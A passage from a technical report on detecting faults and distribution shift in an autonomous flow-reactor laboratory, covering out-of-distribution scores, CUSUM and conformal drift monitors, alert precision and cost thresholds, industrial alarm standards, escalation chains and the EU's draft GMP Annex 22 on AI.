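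In the first formula, t<sub>i</sub> is the run's position along component i, and λ<sub>i</sub> is the normal variance along it. In the second, x<sub>j</sub> is a reading, and x̂<sub>j</sub> is the value the components predict for it. T² is large when a run is an extreme version of the usual pattern, while Q, the residual statistic, is large when the run breaks that pattern.

The example needs only one component, in which temperature and concentration rise together. The run at 110 °C and 0.8 M has a T² of 10, above its 99% limit of 6.6, and a Q of 0. The run at 90 °C and 0.4 M has a T² of 0 and a Q of 2, above its limit of 1.3. In the first run, the optimiser might be testing hotter conditions. In the second, a pump might be diluting the reagent, so the operator should check the pump first. A person could see this difference on a plot of two readings, but would need the statistics for a reactor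 with 30 sensors.

### How well these scores work on chemistry and materials

Researchers usually evaluate an OOD score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 scores for detecting unfamiliar materials, including nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances, on neural networks that predict properties of crystals. They divided the materials in 15 ways, such as nitrides against everything else, trained each network on the larger group and treated the smaller group as unfamiliar. With five properties and four network designs, this gave 264 usable combinations. The best score had an average AUROC of 0.531, where 0.5 is chance, and exceeded 0.55 in only 13.5%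 of the combinations.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the correct labels to separate the two groups. Both the scores and the classifier used the network's internal representation, a list of numbers that summarizes each crystal. For refractive index and shear modulus, the classifier averaged about 0.60 and sometimes came close to 1, so the representation contained information about the groups, some of which the scores had missed. For the other three properties, the classifier did no better than chance. A network can, for instance, predict how strongly a material resists compression from its density and the stiffness of its bonds without retaining which elements it contains, and no score computed from the representation can recover that missing information.

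In 111 of the 264 combinations, the network's error on the "unfamiliar" group was no larger than on the familiar one, so a missed warning would have done no harm there. The distance scores also tended to work better where the error grew more. Still, when used to choose which predictions to withhold, the 15 scores closed at most 37% of the gap between random choice and perfect choice.

The flow reactor's operator can measure distance from the training data directly on temperature, flow rate and ratio, so no information is discarded. The findings of Yu and colleagues matter more for laboratories that use learned representations, such as those with microscopes that choose measurements by deep kernel learning. They did not test distances on the composition itself or scores based on ensembles.

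A model's own uncertainty can be worse than chance at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) tested whether uncertainty was higher for molecules with a core structure absent from the training data. On BACE, a standard collection of enzyme inhibitors, the epistemic uncertainty of an evidential network, which estimates uncertainty in a single pass, had an AUROC of 0.445, where 0.5 is chance. The variance of a Gaussian process scored 0.414. The familiar molecules varied so much in potency that the evidential network gave many of them high uncertainty, while the new ones belonged to more uniform families. Comparing many versions of a network with random connections switched off did better, at 0.675. On a second collection, CDK2, the evidential network reached 0.603.

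*Multi-domain Distribution Learning for De Novo Drug Design* (2025) found that a model's uncertainty was higher for generated molecules with unusual geometry. But the model had generated those molecules itself, so this was an easier test than a new solvent or instrument would be. Before relying on any such score, a laboratory should leave one of its own reagent lots, solvents or instruments out of the training data and check whether the score flags it as unfamiliar.

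### Has the process changed?

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) distinguishes detecting unusual observations from detecting a change in the process that produces them. A process may drift slowly without ever producing an unusual run. At Emerald Cloud Lab, researchers found the faulty check valves by comparing one instrument's scores with those of the others.

A two-sample test compares a recent batch of results with an older one. Suppose the operator does a control run on the flow reactor every eight hours, and the latest five yields are all lower than the five before them. If nothing had changed, randomly shuffling the ten results would have a 1 in 252 chance of putting the five lowest last. The same approach can compare whole distributions of sensor readings, using a measure of the difference between them instead of the ranking.

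Repeated testing makes false warnings likely. An operator who tests fresh data every day and accepts a 5% chance of a false warning each time has a 79% chance of at least one in 30 days. The batch size is also a compromise, because small batches miss small changes and large ones take a long time to fill.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart needs no batches. It adds up small deviations in one direction until they amount to something. To detect a falling yield, the software computes:

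S<sub>new</sub> = max(0, S<sub>old</sub> + z − k)

Here z is the shortfall below the expected yield, in standard deviations. The allowance k, often 0.5, stops ordinary scatter from accumulating. Suppose control runs normally yield 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the chart warns when S exceeds 4:

| Control run | Yield | Shortfall z | Running sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.5 | 0 |
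| 2 | 71% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 67% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 66% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 68% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 66% | 2.0 | 4.5 |

The sixth control triggers the warning, although none of the yields is more than two standard deviations low. If the yield falls by 3 points and stays there, this chart takes an average of about five controls, or a day and a half, to warn. A rule that warns only when a single yield is three standard deviations low takes about 15 controls, or five days.

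Raising the limit on S makes false warnings rarer but delays real ones. With a limit of 4 and independent, normally distributed scatter, the chart gives a false warning about once every 336 controls, or every 112 days. With a limit of 5, false warnings come about every 310 days, and the average delay before a real warning rises to about six controls. The higher limit suits a slowly ageing catalyst, but not a fault that ruins every run.

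When a check fails, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends pausing the optimiser, quarantining every observation since the last valid check, recalibrating, and measuring the references again before resuming. When drift is slow, starting the quarantine from the last control that looked acceptable is too late. In the example, control 5 looked fine, but the sum S had been rising since control 3, so it is safer to start from control 2, when S was last zero. With 11 ordinary runs between controls, this quarantines 44 results instead of 11.

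### Betting against stability

A CUSUM chart will eventually give a false warning if it runs for long enough. A conformal test martingale can limit the chance that this ever happens. It works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed:

1. Give each new result a strangeness score, such as the size of the prediction error.
2. Calculate p, the share of scores, including the new one, that are at least as large. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
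3. Start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by a factor that rewards small values of p, for example 1.5 − p.
4. Give a warning when the stake reaches 100.

If nothing has changed, the factor averages 1, so the stake does not tend to grow. The chance that it reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, no matter how long the laboratory runs. If a change makes p equal 0.1 on every run, the stake grows by 40% each time and passes 100 on the 14th run.

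Real changes are usually subtler, so detecting them with this guarantee takes longer. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports average delays on three real data sets in which the relation between input and result was changed deliberately. With a false-alarm limit of 1%, its method needed between 116 and 190 observations to detect the change. On the superconductor data it needed 173, against 803 for an older method with a comparable guarantee. In the flow reactor, 173 runs would take nearly five days, and a warning that relied on three controls a day would take much longer. Pressure and temperature readings suit this method much better than yields because they arrive every second.

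WATCH also runs a second monitor that tracks only the inputs. If both monitors raise a warning, the inputs have probably shifted too far for the model to handle. If only the main monitor does, the relation between input and result has probably changed. In the reactor, a warning from the main monitor alone could mean either an ageing catalyst or a drifting detector, and the operator would still need the stored sample to tell which.

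Some shifts are harmless. In one test by Prinster and colleagues on medical spending data, the mix of inputs changed after the 500th observation, and the model's 90% intervals became more reliable. An ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, but WATCH, which reweighted the old data to match the new mix, did not. But reweighting can't help much when an optimiser enters a region for the first time, because there are no old runs there to reweight.

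If the software keeps adding new results to its reference set, the results from after a change gradually make one another look normal, and an ageing catalyst becomes the new standard. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) therefore compares every result with a fixed reference set. It also addresses the tendency of many betting methods to lose money during a long quiet period and react slowly afterwards. When a change came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, its method detected the change two to five times faster than earlier ones. The tests used synthetic data and artificially corrupted photographs, and the flow reactor would need 111 days to complete 4,000 runs.

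### Novelty that the optimiser planned

An optimiser is designed to try unfamiliar conditions, but all these methods flag such conditions as a potential problem. If the hottest run so far was at 95 °C and the acquisition function picks 115 °C, the distance score jumps even though the system is working as intended. If the dashboard warned operators every time this happened, they would learn to ignore the warnings.

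The remedy is to record what the optimiser meant to do. Before each run, the software saves the requested settings, their distance from earlier runs, and the predicted yield with its interval. It can then sort whatever is unusual by where it came from:

| What is unusual | Planned? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The requested settings | Yes | Label the run as exploration |
| The gap between requested and measured settings | No | Check the heater and pumps |
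| Something the optimiser doesn't set, such as room temperature or reagent lot | No | Find out what changed |
| A control run or stored sample | No | Hold new results until someone finds the cause |

The control runs give the clearest evidence because the optimiser does not influence them. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) extends this idea with an algorithm that alternates between optimised and standard actions and uses the results of the standard actions for calibration. In the flow reactor, standard actions would then take up half of each day's 36 runs, compared with 8% for three controls a day.

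Control runs also help the operator judge an outlier that may be the campaign's best result. Suppose the model predicts a yield of 70% with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the run gives 93%, which is 3.8 standard deviations above the prediction. The operator can repeat the run and then make a control run, which takes 80 minutes. If the repeat gives 92% and the control gives its usual 70%, the improvement is probably real, although an impurity in the product peak could still be inflating it. If the repeat gives 72%, the cause was probably a one-off fault such as a bubble. If the repeat is high but the control has also risen to 88%, something in the reactor or the detector has changed.

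Separating planned from unplanned novelty fails in several situations. A planned setting can still cause unexpected problems. At 115 °C, for example, the product may decompose or solid may block the tube, so an "exploration" label should never silence a pressure alarm.

Sensor readings also depend on the settings. When the optimiser raises the flow rate, the pressure rises, and so does T². The software can correct for this by predicting the pressure from the settings, but at a new flow rate that prediction is an extrapolation.

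Controls can miss faults that occur only under other conditions. A control run at 80 °C with a 70% yield won't reveal a catalyst that fails only above 110 °C, or a detector that saturates only when the product is very concentrated. A second control near the current best settings can catch some of these faults.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes active oversight, a method in which a second Gaussian process limits the optimiser's choices based on an assessment of the raw data, and a person can step in when results are unexpected. According to the paper, reference measurements are still needed for shifts that the second model doesn't represent.

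### How predictions fare in new territory

Models are weakest at predicting property values outside the known range, but *Known Unknowns* (Segal and Netanyahu, 2025) points out that these are the values anyone looking for a record-breaking material wants. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict such values for molecules by holding back the molecules with the rarest property values and training on the rest. It evaluated more than 150 combinations of model and task, and even the best model's average error was three times as large on the held-back molecules as on ordinary ones.

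The weaker models distinguished the extreme molecules from ordinary ones, but their predictions stayed within the range of the training data, which produced an S-shaped parity plot. In a laboratory, a model like this would underpredict the best results, so a real breakthrough would appear as a large prediction error. Pretraining language models on huge collections of molecules reduced their errors on ordinary molecules by 12 to 35%, but made almost no difference on the extreme ones.

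Better methods improve predictions for unfamiliar materials somewhat. Segal and Netanyahu predict a new material's properties by analogy with pairs of known materials, and report finding three times as many of the materials with extreme values as ordinary methods did. *MOTIF* (2026) used a language model to sort materials into families, then chose the input features that worked across all of them. This lowered the average error on unfamiliar perovskites from 0.122 to 0.111 electronvolts, about 9%. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) set 1,375 prediction tasks on unfamiliar materials and found no model that was best on all of them. It also reports that training models to estimate their uncertainty reduced errors by 70.6%, a figure described as an average in the abstract but as a maximum on three data sets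 in the introduction.

If a laboratory picks runs for testing its model at random from the whole campaign, each one has close neighbours in the training data, made with the same equipment in the same week. *Breath-Dx* (2026), a benchmark for electronic noses that screen breath for disease, uses data from some weeks for training and others for testing because random splits hide sensor drift.

Zhang (2026), in *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted*, tested a model that predicts droplet sizes in microfluidic devices. On randomly chosen test rows, the model's average error was 5.3%, and its 90% intervals contained 91% of the results. On 64 results from other publications, the error was 11.0% and the intervals contained only 55%. Nothing that could be calculated before measuring the droplets reliably showed whether a particular prediction was safe to rely on.

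A few measurements under the new conditions did help. Zhang replayed 107 held-out groups from six public data tables, treating each group as a new laboratory task. Twenty measurements or fewer brought the error back to within 1.25 times its original level for 90% of the groups from a new laboratory, but only 40% of those from a new device. For new chemistry the figure was 94%, or 27% under a stricter reading of the study's rule on measurement noise. The study is a single-author preprint that used existing data and included no laboratory trial. If its results hold for the flow reactor, the 21 runs that the reactor makes overnight would often be enough to adapt the model to a new reagent, but probably not to a redesigned reactor.

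## Deciding which warnings become alerts

The flow reactor can now produce many kinds of warning, including pressure limits, bubble scores, distance scores, control-run charts and signs of a stalled campaign. Most of them belong on the screen, where the operator can read them when convenient. An alert requires the operator to stop other work, or get out of bed, and respond. If a fault is rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts.

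### Why a good detector can be wrong four times out of five

Suppose 1% of the reactor's runs are faulty. A detector catches 95% of the faulty runs and wrongly flags 4% of the sound ones. In 1,000 runs, which take about four weeks, it will produce on average:

- 10 faulty runs × 95% = 9.5 true alerts
- 990 sound runs × 4% = 39.6 false alerts

Alert precision, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, is 9.5 / (9.5 + 39.6), or 19%. The detector classifies 96% of all runs correctly, but sound runs outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the sound runs produces most of the alerts.

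Precision therefore depends on how common faults are where the detector is used. If 26% of runs were faulty, as in the bubble test at Emerald Cloud Lab, the same detector would have a precision of 89%. The precision of Emerald's bubble detector would fall from 92% to about 25% if bubbles were as rare as Gusev and colleagues first assumed.

Catching more faults would barely raise precision, since even a detector that caught all ten would have a precision of only 20%. Cutting the false flags from 4% to 1% of sound runs would raise precision to 49%.

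Each added detector brings its own false alerts. If the reactor has five detectors that each independently flag 4% of sound runs, about 18% of sound runs will trigger at least one. A laboratory that adds a check after every incident can end up with several false alerts a day, although each check looked reasonable when somebody proposed it.

### Adding a second check

A second check can remove most false alerts. Before any check, the odds that a run is faulty are 1 to 99. A flag is 0.95 / 0.04 = 23.75 times as likely on a faulty run as on a sound one, so it multiplies the odds by that much and raises the probability of a fault to 19%. If a second detector is equally good and makes its errors independently, its flag multiplies the odds by 23.75 again and raises the probability to 85%.

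The result depends on how the laboratory combines the two checks:

| Rule for alerting, over 1,000 runs | True alerts | False alerts | Missed faults | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 9.5 | 39.6 | 0.5 | 19% |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 9.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 85% |
| Both must flag, but the second repeats half of the first's false flags | 9.0 | 19.8 | 1.0 | 31% |
| Either may flag, independent errors | 10.0 | 77.6 | 0.03 | 11% |

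Requiring both detectors to flag a run before raising an alert removes 96% of the false alerts but increases the share of missed faults from one in twenty to one in ten. A run that the first detector flags and the second clears has only a 1.2% chance of being faulty, about the same as a run that nobody has checked.

The third row shows how much the independence of the checks matters. Two programs that read the same pump pressure will often make the same mistake, even if they use different mathematics. After a bubble flag, checking the shape of the chromatogram's peaks gives better evidence because it uses another measurement. Injecting the same sample again is better still, if enough of it remains.

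A second check also takes time. Waiting 15 minutes for another chromatogram is acceptable when the only risk is a false yield and the optimiser doesn't receive that yield in the meantime, but not when solvent may be leaking.

### When an alert is worth its cost

How sure the software should be before it alerts anyone depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a run is faulty. C<sub>false</sub> is the cost of a false alert, and C<sub>miss</sub> is the extra loss when a real fault goes unreported. The expected costs are:

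- If the software sends an alert: (1 − p) × C<sub>false</sub>
- If it stays silent: p × C<sub>miss</sub>

Sending the alert is cheaper when p × C<sub>miss</sub> is greater than (1 − p) × C<sub>false</sub>. Rearranging gives the rule:

p > C<sub>false</sub> / (C<sub>false</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub>)

Suppose a false alert takes 10 minutes of the operator's time and a missed fault wastes 190 minutes, for example by spoiling four 40-minute runs and adding half an hour of work to remove the bad data from the model. The threshold for an alert is then a fault probability of 10 / (10 + 190), or 5%. At that threshold, the operator accepts 19 false alerts for every true one, because 19 false alerts take the same 190 minutes as one missed fault.

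By this rule, the detector with a precision of 19% is well worth having. Over 1,000 runs, its false alerts and missed faults waste about 490 minutes, whereas ten undetected faults would waste 1,900. Requiring both independent checks to agree reduces the wasted time to about 200 minutes, even though it misses more faults. Alerting when either check flags a run increases it to about 780.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities. If the software reports 6% for runs that are faulty only 1% of the time, it will send alerts that take an average of 9.9 minutes each and save 1.9. Detector scores are often too high because developers train detectors on data with extra faults. Suppose developers train a network on one faulty run for every ten sound ones, and its scores are accurate for that mixture. In a laboratory with one faulty run for every 99 sound ones, the odds of a fault are about a tenth as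 high, so a score of 50% corresponds to about a 9% chance of a fault.

Checking a low probability takes many runs. If the software correctly assigns each run a 5% chance of a fault, an operator who investigates 60 such runs still has about a 5% chance of finding none. The operator also has to inspect some runs that the detector didn't flag, since otherwise nobody will know how many faults it misses.

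The rule applies to each alert separately, so it also leaves out the operator's limited attention. With the costs above, an alert with a 6% chance of a fault saves an average of 2 minutes, and one with a 19% chance saves about 29. Both pass the 5% threshold, but if they arrive together while the operator is busy with another machine, responding to the weaker one may delay work on the stronger one by ten minutes. A laboratory with more alerts than its operator can handle should therefore rank them by expected saving and urgency, and raise the threshold until the number of alerts is manageable.

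### What process plants require of an alarm

Chemical plants and refineries have had this problem for decades, and their engineers have written standards for it. The main standards are ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association also publishes a widely used guide, EEMUA 191. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compiles targets from all three.

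These documents use "alarm" much as this report uses "alert", to indicate a problem that requires the operator to act. Siemens (2021) concludes from ISA-18.2 that engineers should not configure an alarm if nothing unacceptable would happen without a response. "Reactor pressure will reach 6 bar in 40 minutes: lower the flow rate" passes this test, but "Optimiser exploring at 115 °C" does not.

Plants decide these cases through alarm rationalisation, in which a team from several disciplines reviews each potential alarm and records the reason for it. For the flow reactor, a useful record would name the likely cause, the required action, the time available and the consequence of doing nothing. If the team can't agree on an action, the warning belongs on a display or in a log.

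Each alarm also needs a priority, which engineers usually base on the severity of the consequence and the time left to prevent it. The IChemE Safety Centre gives a target of about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high priority. If half the alarms are marked high, operators can't use the label to decide which of those to handle first.

The guidance also sets tolerable rates for each operator:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
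|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Stale alarms, active for a long period such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 (ISA and IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Alarms that switch on and off within a short time | None | More than 5 |

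The first target is based on the IChemE Safety Centre's estimate that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. One alarm every ten minutes would therefore take up all of the operator's time.

Published limits on alarm rates differ. An article in the trade magazine Chemical Engineering attributes such targets to the same three documents. In the copy hosted by Emerson, which makes control systems, the target is fewer than 288 alarms a day, with action required above 432. The IChemE Safety Centre classes two alarms every ten minutes, or 288 a day, as sub-optimal. ISA acknowledges that not everyone agrees with the numbers, and that the right rate depends on the process and on how hard the alarms are to deal with.

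None of these rates suits the flow reactor. One alarm every ten minutes would be 144 a day, or four for every run. The IChemE Safety Centre says that its targets are based on a large plant with a central control room, and that smaller plants may need to adjust them. Those large plants also have staff in the control room at night, when the reactor's operator is asleep.

A laboratory can set its limit on false calls according to how many its operators will tolerate. Suppose the operator accepts one false call a week at night. The reactor makes 147 night runs a week, so all the detectors together may wrongly trigger a call on about 0.7% of them. The single detector flags 4% of sound runs, so it would cause almost six false calls a week. If two independent checks both had to flag a run before anyone was called, there would be about one false call every four weeks.

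### Stopping one fault from causing a flood

Average alarm rates are a poor guide to how an alarm system performs during a plant upset. The IChemE Safety Centre observes that most alarm systems fail at these times, when operators need them most. It defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, lasting until the rate drops below five. According to Chemical Engineering, operators may manage ten alarms in ten minutes for a short time if the alarms are simple, but rates in the hundreds that last for hours are common, and operators are then likely to miss important alarms.

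One flow reactor can't produce hundreds of alarms, but a single fault may still set off several. If a pump fails, the flow and pressure fall, the product peak disappears, the yield drops to nearly zero, and the distance score jumps, and each change can trigger its own alarm. The methods that industrial plants use against alarm floods can reduce them to one useful message.

**Grouping** combines warnings that probably have the same cause. The operator gets one alert, "Pump A has stopped", with the other four warnings listed beneath it. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that without a clear alarm policy, causes and effects tend to appear with similar priority. But grouping can hide a second fault that happens at the same time, so the software should only group warnings that the first event could have caused. For example, a wet drip tray should always produce its own alert.

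**Suppression** stops an alert from reaching the operator while the condition that triggers it is expected or already known. When the reactor flushes its tube with solvent, a missing product peak is normal, so the software can suppress that alert until the next run. An operator can "shelve" a nuisance alert for a limited time, and it then becomes active again. The dashboard should keep a list of suppressed alerts in view, or the person who takes over at 08:00 may assume that a faulty sensor is working.

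**Delay** requires a condition to last for a set time before it triggers an alert. With a limit of 5.5 bar and a 30-second delay, a brief pressure spike when a valve turns won't trigger one. If solid is slowly blocking the tube and the pressure is rising by 1 bar an hour, it will rise by less than 0.01 bar during the delay. But if a sudden blockage raises the pressure by 0.1 bar a second, the reactor will pass its 6-bar limit five seconds after reaching 5.5 bar, before the alert triggers. The cut-off that protects the reactor therefore needs a separate limit without that delay.

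**Hysteresis**, also called a deadband, uses one limit to start an alert and another to end it. If the pressure fluctuates between 5.4 and 5.6 bar, a single limit at 5.5 bar can trigger dozens of alerts in an hour. If the alert starts at 5.5 bar and ends only below 5.2 bar, the same fluctuation triggers only one alert.

Plants often begin with the "bad actors", the few alarms that most often go off unnecessarily. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests applying proposed changes to the past month's or year's alarms to estimate their effect. If a laboratory has complete logs, developers can easily replay the last 1,000 runs before turning on a new alert and count how often it would have woken somebody. In a bulletin for its own research facilities, NIH (2022) recommends comparing alarm data with target rates and with the facility's first measurements.

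### How people respond to frequent false alarms

Experiments suggest that operators won't investigate every alert, although the calculations so far have assumed that they do. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton had people respond to alarms while they worked on another task. About 90% of the participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. Most of the others responded to all of the alarms or to none.

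If the flow reactor's operator did the same and chose alerts at random, they would respond to about 1.8 of the 9.5 true alerts from the single detector, which has 19% precision. With two independent checks and 85% precision, they would respond to 7.7 of 9.0. The combined check detects slightly fewer faults, but the operator would deal with about four times as many. Real operators have other information to help them choose, so the actual difference should be smaller.

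False alarms may also do more harm than misses. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 undergraduates perform a tracking task and monitor a system with an automated aid. An aid prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms made participants less willing to act on the aid's alarms and to trust it when it was silent, while misses appeared to reduce only their trust in its silence. Someone who doesn't trust the aid's silence has to watch the system themselves.

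Evidence from real work is less clear. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 alerts about possible conflicts between aircraft, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them later. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

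The controllers were experts who were already watching the traffic, so they could judge an alert immediately. An operator at the laboratory bench with the pressure trace in view can do much the same, but one woken at 03:00 has to get up, log in and investigate whether the alert is real. A precision that is acceptable during the day may therefore be too low at night.

### Alarms that show how likely a fault is

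An ordinary alarm has two states, so an 85% chance of a fault can look the same as a 19% chance. A likelihood alarm has several levels that indicate how probable the fault is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Participants did a tracking task while also deciding whether a set of numbers came from a signal, and the alarm used colour or synthetic speech to indicate how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that graded alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load.

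Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded alarms with two-state alarms in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014). Their participants also had two tasks, and some could check an alarm against the raw data. With graded alarms, people trusted the system more, complied with it more often and did better on both tasks. The option to check the data improved responses to both kinds of alarm, but checking worsened performance on the other task only with two-state alarms.

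This supports giving the flow reactor two alert levels, such as "probable fault" for runs that both checks flag and "possible fault" for runs still waiting for the second check. It also supports linking each alert directly to the trace or chromatogram behind it. But participants in such experiments get many alarms in a short session, while the reactor's operator might get two in a week. Graded alarms also depend on calibration, because operators will stop paying attention to "probable fault" if it is wrong most of the time.

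Adding many alert levels has little benefit. A laboratory with ten faults in four weeks can't verify that its 60% alerts differ from its 70% alerts, and the operator would probably do the same thing for both. Each level should correspond to a different response. Similar questions arise in industrial control rooms, where researchers have tested alarm prioritisation with working operators.

### Whom to call, and what to do if nobody answers

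The channel for a warning should depend on how soon somebody has to act. The table gives one possible arrangement for the flow reactor, based on design judgement rather than testing.

| Warning | What the operator has to do | How it reaches them |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent in the drip tray | Stop the pumps, then find the leak | Phone call at any hour |
| Pressure forecast to reach 6 bar within an hour | Lower the flow rate or flush the tube | Phone call at any hour |
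| Reagent will run out at 04:40 | Refill the bottle | Message at 17:30, before the operator leaves |
| Bubble flag confirmed by the chromatogram | Approve a repeat of the run | List at 08:00, with the yield on hold |
| Control runs drifting downwards | Measure the stored sample | List at 08:00, with new results on hold |
| Best yield unchanged for two nights | Review the campaign settings | Weekly review |
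| Planned run far from earlier ones | Nothing | Label on the screen |

A well-timed reagent warning can prevent a night call. If the operator sees it at 17:30, they can refill the bottle in two minutes, so nobody has to drive to the laboratory at 04:40.

The cost rule can help with borderline cases. Suppose a fault spoils every run until somebody fixes it, and a false call at night counts as a loss of 60 minutes because it interrupts the operator's sleep. At 22:00, ten hours before the operator arrives, missing a fault would waste 600 minutes, so the threshold for calling is a 60 / 660, or 9%, chance of a fault. At 07:00 only an hour is left and the threshold is 50%. A single flag, with its 19% chance of a fault, therefore justifies a call until about 03:50 and can wait after that. Most laboratories would prefer a simpler rule, but this one shows why the same alert may justify a call in the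 evening and only an entry on the morning list before dawn.

An alert should go to someone who can carry out the action it calls for. A chemist at home can stop the pumps from a laptop but can't tighten a leaking fitting. For that, the system should call someone who lives near the laboratory and has a key.

If the operator doesn't answer within a fixed time, an escalation chain calls someone else. The waits must be short enough to leave time to prevent the harm. In the earlier leak example, detection, diagnosis and action take 14 of the 30 minutes before the tray overflows, which leaves 16 for reaching someone. The system can try three people for 5 minutes each. Even if the third answers at the last moment, the pumps stop after 29 minutes.

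If three people each answer 80% of the time, independently of one another, at least one will answer 99.2% of the time. A telephone outage would make all three unreachable at once, so the backup should use another route, such as the building's security desk. The chain also needs a last step that requires no human. For the leak, that step is stopping the pumps. For a doubtful yield, keeping the result out of the model until morning is enough.

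An operator may acknowledge an alert and then fall asleep again, so the system should keep the alert open until the condition clears or the operator takes an action, and resume calling after a set time if neither happens. Everyone in the escalation chain should also be able to see who has accepted the alert. Otherwise two people may send conflicting commands, or each may assume that the other is handling it.

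Finally, if no alerts arrive, the alert system may have failed. A regular test call to each person checks the whole route from the sensor to the phone at their bedside, including whether somebody has set the phone to silent.

### Annex 22 and the laboratories it would cover

Most AI-controlled laboratories can choose their own thresholds and responses, but medicines manufacturers may soon have rules for some of these. In the European Union, manufacturers must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), and a proposed addition to the GMP guidelines, Annex 22, deals with artificial intelligence.

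The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international group of medicines inspectorates, consulted on draft Annex 22 from July to October 2025 and received about 1,300 comments. The annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (European Medicines Agency [EMA], 2026) includes the EMA's plan to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as the expected publication date.

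The draft text, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, addresses uncertain predictions in three places:

- **Confidence scores.** When a company tests a model that predicts or classifies data, the system should, where applicable, log the model's confidence score for each outcome.
- **"Undecided" outcomes.** The model should have a suitable threshold, so that it makes predictions only when appropriate. If the confidence score is very low, the company should consider having the model report "undecided".
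- **Input drift.** The company should regularly check that the input data are still within the range and intended use the model was tested for, and should define metrics for drift.

The draft gives no numerical threshold, so a company would have to work out its own, for example with the cost rule. Somebody also has to handle each "undecided" result. If 5% of the flow reactor's runs were undecided, there would be 50 in four weeks, about as many as the single detector's alerts. Putting these runs on the morning list and holding their results would avoid interrupting anyone.

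Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online of why input monitoring matters. A drug company used a model to classify the risk of production deviations, and its quality team approved every classification. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. Without familiar words such as "sterile", it rated every deviation there low or medium, although some should have been high. Each rating looked plausible alone, and the team noticed the pattern only when it compared several months of results by site.

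A detector can also fail silently on an unfamiliar instrument. The flow reactor's single detector should flag about 5% of runs, so if it is working, there is less than a 1% chance that it flags none of 100 runs. When an instrument has had no alerts for three days, it is worth testing the detector with a known fault, though the instrument may be in excellent condition.

Annex 22 would apply to computerised systems used to manufacture medicines and their active substances, where a model directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. That could include a factory's quality-control laboratory if a model helps decide whether to accept a batch. It would not cover a university laboratory or a company's early research. According to EMA's work plan, the agency's current GMP updates concern medicines for humans, because veterinary medicines have had separate rules since July 2026.

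Even in a medicines factory, the draft would rule out most of the controllers in this report for critical uses. Models for these uses must be both static, meaning they do not learn during use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. The flow reactor's optimiser learns from every run, so it is not static. A Gaussian process with fixed data and settings could meet both requirements, since it gives the same predictions and uncertainties each time for the same input. The draft explicitly excludes large language models from critical uses.

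These exclusions may change. In *Good manufacturing practice*, its announcement of a workshop held on 30 June and 1 July 2026, EMA asked experts how Annex 22 could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models. It also asked what would ensure timely escalation when safeguards fail or detect uncertainty, and whether such models should remain excluded from some critical decisions regardless of the safeguards.

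## Showing uncertainty on the screen

An alert brings the operator to the dashboard, where they have to choose an action. A designer can therefore start from the possible actions and work backwards to the layout. For the flow reactor, the main ones are:

| Action | What the operator needs to see first |
|---|---|
| Leave the campaign alone | That the unusual settings were planned, and that the latest control run was normal |
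| Repeat a run | The trace that casts doubt on it, and whether any sample is left |
| Hold results back from the model | Which results came after the last good control run |
| Change the search range or the goal | The best results plotted against each condition, and the expected improvement still available |
| Lower the flow rate or flush the tube | The pressure trend, the limit, and the forecast time of reaching it |
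| Stop the pumps | Where the liquid is going, and whether the last command has taken effect |
| Send someone to the room | Which part has failed, and who is near enough to fix it |

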